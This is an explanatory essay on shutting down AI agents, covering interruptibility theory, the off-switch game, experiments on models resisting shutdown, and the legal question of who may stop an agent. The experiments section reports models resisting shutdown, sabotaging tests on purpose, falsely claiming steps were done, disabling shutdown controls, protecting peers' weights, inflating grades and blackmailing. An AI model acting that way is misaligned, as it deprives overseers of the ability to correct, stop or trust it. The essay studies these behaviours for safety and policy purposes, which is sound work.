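Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied the narrower problem that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions during training. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from the yard and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. Staff stop it on half its trips to the yard, and it earns nothing on those trips. The learning method Sarsa estimates the value of a trip from what the robot actually does next, including the forced stops. Its estimate for the yard would be 5, so the robot would learn to stay indoors. Another method, Q-learning, uses the best action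 available next, whether or not the robot takes it, so its estimate would still be 10.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" in this sense, and that engineers can easily modify Sarsa to be so too. But their result concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that reads about its off switch in a company document could reason about the switch without ever having been interrupted.

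In 2024, Thornley defined the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it expects a better outcome without it, and will press the button itself if it expects a worse one. The proof has six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it has no preference about tampering with the button apart from the consequences.

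Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The order changes what the dog prefers. An agent might respond to a shutdown request in the same way, either because it values doing what people ask or because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley's proof doesn't rule this out, but it does mean designers have to build the agent to respond for one of those two reasons.

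Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. It compares outcomes only when they last equally long, so it has no reason to give anything up for extra time. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more moves. According to Thorstad, the agents did nearly as well as possible at collecting coins in whatever time they had, and chose the length of the game almost at random.

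Thorstad objects that choosing at random between short and long games lowers an agent's winnings. If the short game offers one coin and the long one offers 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100 every time. Using an agent that never extends its own running time would be a reasonable tradeoff for safety when checking invoices, but less so when monitoring a patient, where the agent's job is to stay on.

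### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple model around the idea that a person's decision to stop an agent carries information. The agent aims to benefit the person but isn't sure what would. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The agent's choices are worth:

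- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an overseer who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- deferring to an overseer who errs a fifth of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

Deferring to the overseer works better because the overseer blocks most of the bad actions and allows most of the good ones. If the overseer never errs, an agent can't do better than defer, however confident it is. If the overseer can err, whether deferring is best depends on the agent's confidence.

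| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer, if the overseer errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

When the agent is more than about 89% confident that its action is good, it does better by bypassing the overseer. An agent certain of +10 gets 10 by acting and only 8 by deferring, because the overseer would wrongly stop it a fifth of the time. Bypassing the overseer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But people most need to be able to stop an agent that is wrongly certain. If the true odds are still 60 to 40, such an agent acts anyway, at an expected value of −2.

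Making an agent less confident also has a drawback, because an agent that is too unsure of what people want can't choose useful actions. In the model, the agent's only source of information is the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the agent could learn what people want elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information to the model and finds that giving the agent or the overseer more of it can make the agent defer more or less.

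The biggest assumption is that the agent is trying to benefit the person. If training has given it some other goal, it learns nothing about how to achieve that goal from the person's objection.

Nayebi tries to avoid this dependence by scoring the agent on five things in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that the best strategy in a one-step game meets the conditions for corrigibility that apply there. He extends the result to longer games in which sub-agents inherit the same five scores.

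The deference score is +1 when the agent proposes an action and waits, and −1 when it acts without approval. An agent that maximised this score would be safe, but it could no longer work unsupervised because it would ask before every action. The accountant would have to approve 2,000 steps in a night.

Nayebi's result for longer games, which allows for slight errors in the scores learned in training, also applies only if the discount factor γ is below one-ninth. This factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The limit follows because the smallest safety margin is at most α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, but must exceed a term larger than 8α₄ × γ ÷ (1 − γ). An agent with so low a γ would give almost no weight to anything two steps ahead, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover an agent that plans a night's work.

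Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. This matters if an attacker has altered the agent. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but beyond those steps people need a way to detect and respond to failures.

### What agents do in tests

Researchers have to run experiments to learn how language models respond to being stopped, because the models don't have five ranked scores or a stated probability that an action is good.

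Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what each of seven models did next. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and real developers' sessions. With 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

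The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. These rates are low for a single agent, but if ten sub-agents each had an independent 3.6% chance of carrying on, at least one would do so 31% of the time.

Agents do much worse when the decision is about their own future. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves such a decision to the agent, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome its user needed, and in 70% of those episodes the outcome never happened. The rate of resistance ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents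 resisted most often, 69% of the time, when they had to give up access or computing power.

The resistance was often hard to see. In 35% of the episodes that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step and never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. The main scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and no one reviewing the decision, so the 26.4% figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work.

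Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to keep such pressure low. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control, and the rules usually prohibited the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points.

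AI models may also interfere with the shutdown of other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study, reported in April 2026, in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz set seven models to work at a fictional company. Each had to grade another model's performance or manage the files that held that model's weights, including deleting files from a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the models to protect their peer, but all seven did so at significant rates by inflating grades, disabling shutdown mechanisms or moving the weights to safety.

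Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records showed a good working relationship with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro moved the peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused. Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time with a peer and 1% without one. The final version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and finds the same behaviour.

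*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and found the same trend in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Why the agents carried on

Some agents do seem to act on what will happen to them. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a short knowledge test on which a high score would lead to its replacement and the deletion of its weights. The agent deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. In their main scenarios, the agent blocked permanent deletion in 24% of episodes and blocked a switch to a restricted mode in 12%.

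Eagerness to finish the task explains other cases better. Of the six wordings that Biyani and colleagues tried, a notice that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, as one would expect if agents carried on because the task was unfinished. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi K3 responded to one by deciding to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were also pursuing a task, finding test answers, when they repeatedly regained access that staff had revoked.

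An agent may also resist shutdown to protect other people's interests. When Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes. The rate was 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, which a human assistant might also hesitate to delete. The replication of the peer study found that models protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected other models from shutdown. This counts against loyalty among AIs and fits better with "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", which the original researchers suggested in a quote in Rogelberg (2026), *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*.

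Ambiguous instructions explain some of the most striking early results. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would shut them down. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, but they had been told to solve the problems and not told to allow the shutdown. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

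An agent may also have good reason to doubt a stop request. Biyani and colleagues ran some of their tests without the signature check, and separately hid false stop requests in files that the agents read. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a real stop, with signature check | Ignored a real stop, without it | Obeyed a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
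| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check whether a request to stop was real, those that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to obey false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, so its apparent resistance was probably caution. Doubt can't explain all non-compliance, however, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was real.

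Finally, the tests may be too artificial. Kahn reports a Google DeepMind finding that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that companies' real prompts rarely stress it. But the peer study's prompts didn't stress it either, and its rates were still high. Artificial tests can also understate the problem, because models can recognise a test and behave better as a result. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

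The experiments suggest that agents doing ordinary work usually stop when they get a clear request they can verify, and that when they don't, they are more often trying to finish their work than to survive. Concern for their own future appears mainly when the stakes for the agent are high. The remedy depends on the cause. Pausing an agent instead of deleting it should help when it is trying to preserve itself, while clear priorities and a plan for the unfinished work should help when it is eager to finish its work.

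### What an outside switch still needs from the agent

Every request Biyani and colleagues sent left the model to decide whether to stop. A working outside mechanism can stop the agent without needing its consent at that moment, whatever its reason for wanting to continue.

A stop is also harder to block if it happens by default. In the main SurvAIval scenarios, where the agent had to take the step itself, agents resisted in 30% of episodes and blocked the outcome in 82% of those, mostly by putting the step off. When the step was scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, agents resisted in 35% of episodes but blocked the outcome in fewer than half of those. A lease has the same advantage, since an agent can't defeat it by doing nothing. Some agents did cancel the scheduled job, which is another reason to keep such controls out of the agent's reach.

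The agent's disposition matters most before anyone orders a shutdown. In the hours before the order, an agent with broad access could start sub-agents nobody knows about, obtain extra credentials or copy a model elsewhere, so that ending its process is no longer enough to stop it. Tight permissions reduce the reliance on the agent's restraint, but an agent that administers servers needs permissions that it could also use to keep itself running.

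People also rely on agents for information about faults. An agent that leaves its own mistakes out of a report delays the decision to stop it, as does a monitoring agent that is lenient with its peers. In the earlier example, people detected 90% of faults and the whole chain worked about 80% of the time. If a monitoring agent withheld a fifth of those detections, the chain would work only about 64% of the time, even though the switch still worked as well as before. Records that agents can't edit and checks that don't go through another agent would recover some of that loss.

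Honesty matters during a wind-down too, because a switch can't make an agent report truthfully how far it got.

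## Who may give the command, and how it can be abused

A switch that works without the agent's cooperation still needs someone to press it. One state owned the D-21B, the bomber and the mission, so an order from anyone outside its chain of command could only be an error or an attack. Under the concept that Yost circulated in 1968, the NRO managed the programme, the CIA handled contracts and security, and the Joint Chiefs would take operational control once the drone was ready. Maintenance staff had to confirm the system was fit to fly, but the senior Air Force officer made the final decision.

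Several parties can have authority to shut down the same AI agent. Each may have a legitimate claim to stop it, and some may never have heard of each other.

### Six possible holders

The table lists the usual candidates. One company often fills two or more of these roles, most commonly as developer and host.

| Holder | What it can usually see | What it can stop | What it may be liable for |
|---|---|---|---|
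| Developer | Training and test results | Future releases of the model | Defects, misleading safety claims |
| Model host | Requests, replies and the account behind them | Model calls, from one account or all of them | Breaking its service contract |
| Cloud provider | Machines, network traffic and bills | Machines and accounts it rents out | Breaking its service contract, poor security |
| Deploying firm | The goal, the business context and the logs | The process and the credentials it issued | What the agent does in the firm's name |
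| User | The conversation and the result | Their own session | Unlawful instructions |
| Government | What companies report and investigators find | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | Exceeding its legal powers |

The last column varies between countries and contracts, and courts have settled little of it. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a passenger. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and other alleged attacks by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so even a ruling against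 it might do little to clarify the responsibilities of a developer that only supplies a model.

The holders who know most about an agent's task can often stop the fewest instances. The building-supplies firm can stop only its own. The model's host can stop every instance, but it knows the firm only as one of many customers whose agents read invoices. The host could learn more by studying its customers' work closely, but many of them would refuse.

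### When the holders disagree

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange 300 drug deliveries a night. At 2 a.m. the company that developed and hosts the model discovers that the model marks about one delivery in 500 as confirmed when nobody has confirmed it. The same fault affects a thousand customers, most of whom do no checks of their own, so the developer wants to refuse all calls to the model until it has a fix.

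The hospital wants the agent to keep running. It expects 0.6 false confirmations that night, and its staff can phone the wholesaler about the urgent orders. Without the agent, the night staff might arrange 100 deliveries by phone, leaving 200 late. Both sides have a good case because the developer counts the harm across all its customers, while the hospital counts only its own.

If the developer wanted to stop the agent overnight and the hospital wanted to keep it running, the developer would prevail, at least until morning. An agent like this can run only while the host, the cloud provider and the hospital all supply their parts, so any one of them can stop it. The hospital could sue for breach of contract afterwards. If the hospital ran the weights on its own servers, it would prevail instead, and the developer could only send a warning.

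A narrower stop would suit both. The developer could cut off only the customers who don't confirm within an hour that a person is checking the deliveries. But it would need a way to reach customers at night, and it would have to set out the rule in their contracts.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off all its customers to make sure it complied. Americans lost access too, although the order didn't cover them.

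The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Customers could not judge who was right because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out.

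### The stop channel as a weakness

Giving the stop command to more holders makes it more likely that someone can stop a dangerous agent, but it also raises the risk of stopping a harmless one. If each of six holders independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a wrongful stop, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6%.

Some wrongful stops are mistakes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Nobody had ordered those computers to stop, but the update channel meant to protect them could also disable them all at once.

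An intruder can do the same on purpose. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the management network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, and disabled tens of thousands of its customers' modems. Operators in Germany could no longer monitor 5,800 wind turbines remotely. Viasat found that the attackers had used legitimate management commands, so the modems had worked as designed and the failure was in controlling who could send those commands.

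The hardest case is abuse by someone who is authorized to give the command but has other interests. A host could cut off an agent that works for a competitor, or threaten to do so during an argument over prices. A government could stop the agents a newspaper relies on just before an election. A password can't prevent this kind of abuse because the person giving the command already has it.

### Missiles without a destruct command

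American ballistic missiles carry destruct systems on test flights, and officials used one to destroy a Minuteman during a 2011 test at Vandenberg. Operational missiles don't carry these systems, and nobody can recall or destroy them after launch.

The usual explanation is that an enemy who stole the codes could destroy a whole attack in flight. Even a suspected theft might weaken deterrence, since each side would wonder whether the missiles still worked. A receiver and explosive charges also add weight and might fail or go off by accident. Some people add that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds.

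Sherman Frankel, a physicist, argued in 1990 that these reasons weren't good enough. An accidental or unauthorised launch could start a nuclear war, and he thought that modern codes could keep an enemy from misusing a destruct command. A code would at least be hard to guess. A 64-bit code has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so if an enemy could try 1,000 a second throughout a half-hour flight, the chance of hitting the right one would be about one in ten trillion. But an enemy would be much more likely to steal the code or bribe someone who knew it, and that risk can't be calculated in the same way.

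Leaving out the command is also risky. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Nobody was hurt, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistan had only minutes to work out what was coming.

The D-21B's planners compromised by leaving the command receiver on while the bomber crew could use it and switching it off before the drone reached hostile territory. Most AI agents need less caution. If someone wrongly stops an agent that processes invoices, the firm loses some hours of work. An agent that defends a network needs more, because an attacker would want to stop it first. Its owner should keep the stop channel off the network it defends.

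### Nvidia's chips and the fear of a foreign switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to report their location, and the regulator said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It wanted Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way for an outsider to get in.

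Nvidia denied it. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could find and the chip's owner could not remove. He contrasted it with the feature for wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner chooses and controls. Even so, Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

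Nvidia had sales to protect, but its argument against a secret switch is sound, because one leaked key could disable chips all over the world. That argument is weaker against an open scheme such as the offline licences that Petrie proposed, since a chip with such a licence doesn't accept remote commands that an intruder could send. Beijing would still have objected, because a foreign regulator could let the licences run out, and better encryption wouldn't make China trust that regulator any more.

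### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had a similar fear about an American supplier. It had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in late 2025 it asked the company to allow them "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court.

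Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Commanders have good reason not to want a mission to depend on a phone call to a supplier.

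Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records unrebutted evidence that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military has deployed it. The company also can't see the military's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. The version for national security customers has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic also said it had imposed the two restrictions because Claude wasn't reliable enough for those uses. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argued on appeal that the Pentagon could simply not buy the product if it disliked the terms.

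The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it publicly, denied the company a fair process and exceeded its authority under the first of the two laws. By then the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still maintained that it could not trust Anthropic.

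On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). He also found that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

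Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The government made this point before the appeal was decided, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as still open in mid-November. After the California ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

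Even without a switch, a developer keeps some influence over what its customers run. Anthropic trains each new model, and the Pentagon has to accept it or keep the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test every model before using it, which should catch most problems but could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Any developer's models carry that risk, which is why the argument about Anthropic was ultimately about trust.

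If an agent went wrong on one of these military systems, only the Pentagon and its contractors could see or stop it. This is close to the D-21B's arrangement, in which one state controlled everything. The case also gives developers a reason not to keep a remote stop, even for safety, because a customer might treat the stop itself as a threat.

### Protecting the switch

A digital signature on every stop command is the basic protection against intruders. The command should also name its target and include the time and a serial number, or else an intruder could record a genuine command and send it again later. A signature proves only that somebody used the signing key, and that person may have stolen it or may be its rightful holder acting for bad reasons.

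Requiring a second person to approve a stop helps with both problems but can block needed stops. Suppose each approver independently backs a needed stop in time with probability 0.95 and backs a harmful one with probability 0.05.

| Who must approve | Needed stops that go ahead | Wrongful stops that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 5% |
| Either of two | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 90.3% | 0.3% |
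| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three people to agree is better than relying on one person on both counts. If each person approves a needed stop 95% of the time, the probability that at least two approve it is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or about 0.993. The advantage shrinks if the three are colleagues who have all read the same misleading alert, and finding a second person takes time. The bomber crew had about nine minutes in which they could see a fault and act on it, so a second approval from Washington would have been useless to them. A sensible rule for agents would let one person pause an agent immediately but require two people to delete its work or restart the agent.

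Limiting the scope of each command reduces the damage from a bad one. MuleSoft's kill switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios. A junior employee could safely have the power to end a session, while stopping a whole account might require approval from two senior people. In June 2026 Anthropic apparently had no quick way to cut off only foreign nationals, so an order that covered only some users led it to cut off everyone.

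Logs make a wrongful stop harder to hide, though they can't prevent one. A useful log records who gave the order, the evidence for it, what stopped, and when. Neither the agent nor the person giving the order should be able to edit it. A customer who loses money can then show what happened, and anyone who holds the switch and is tempted to misuse it knows this.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the power to stop a "high-risk" AI system to the people who use it. Such systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", so cutting the power may not be enough. Article 26 requires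 the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also has a two-person rule for systems that identify people by their face or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that looks for duplicate invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so Article 14 wouldn't settle a dispute like the Pentagon's.

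The United States has no comparable law, but on 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government give the final order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. It would also require them to report serious incidents within 15 days.

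After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to save the model's weights and telemetry, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance. This shutdown would preserve the evidence, unlike the D-21B's charge, which destroyed most of it along with the drone.

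A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day. For the smallest of them, the maximum fine would be nearly fifteen times their daily revenue from it.

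Lieu mainly argues that the government shouldn't have to improvise. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote in an opinion piece. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from his office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the June order against Anthropic, for which the government had to make awkward use of an export law.

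The bill may not fit either case. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and companies qualify through systems they offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. A lawyer could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The bill may not fit the June order because the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, and a possible way around a model's safeguards probably wouldn't count as one.

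The bill is very broad in other respects. An incident would include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its "developer or operator" didn't intend. Read literally, this could include an agent that emails suppliers about debts that don't exist. It's also unclear what would happen if the operator intended the goal and the developer didn't, which is roughly what Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

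Dawson (2026), in *License to Kill*, warns that a government could use a kill switch to silence dissent or punish opponents. She adds that one country could shut down a foreign company's systems and disrupt other countries that depend on them. Her first worry is partly overstated, because she describes the test as "catastrophic harm", while the bill lists more specific incidents. But the Secretary would decide whether such an incident had happened, and a company would have to obey before any court reviewed the evidence.

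As of late November 2026, the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Members of Congress have also introduced related bills. According to McEachran, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write standards for controlling agents, and Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in September.

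Britain has so far offered principles instead of a law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It should be easy to get governments to agree that humans must stay in control, but they will find it harder to agree on which humans, particularly when a company in one country hosts agents that another country's hospitals depend on.

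### Ending an agent's authority by contract

Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal kill switch" that would work through private contracts. Before an agent starts work, its owner and the companies it deals with would agree on what it may do and what would end its authority. Triggers could include a breach of the terms, an instruction from the owner, an official ruling or the creation of an unregistered copy. Software outside the agent would check each action against the agreement.

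When a trigger occurred, the system would cancel the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, so sub-agents would lose their authority at the same moment. The agents could keep running, but the systems of companies that had joined the scheme would reject them, so they couldn't complete a purchase or sign anything with those companies. If an agent's sudden shutdown would do harm, the parties could agree to narrow its powers instead, or to give notice first.

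Cancelling a credential doesn't settle who pays for what the agent does next. Under the common law of England, the United States and many other countries, someone who has presented an agent as authorised may stay bound by its deals with people who don't know that the authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man had let a trader believe that another person could buy goods on his behalf. The man then became insane, which ended that person's actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying goods. The court held that the man had to pay for them.

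The same could happen to the building-supplies firm. Suppose it cancels a purchasing agent's authority at 9 p.m., and at 9:04 the agent orders 200 bags of cement from a merchant who doesn't know about the cancellation. The firm may well have to pay. Under the proposed scheme, the merchant's software would receive the cancellation and refuse the order. If the message didn't get through, the credential would expire at a set time, limiting how long the firm could be liable for the agent's orders. The log would record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so the two companies could work out who should bear any loss in between.

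The scheme needs the other companies to take part. A merchant that never joined wouldn't receive the cancellation, and Blycha and colleagues accept that a notice in a public register would bind outsiders only if legislators passed a law to that effect. The scheme also wouldn't stop somebody from running a copied model on their own hardware, though it would limit what the copy could buy or sign. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among the remaining work.
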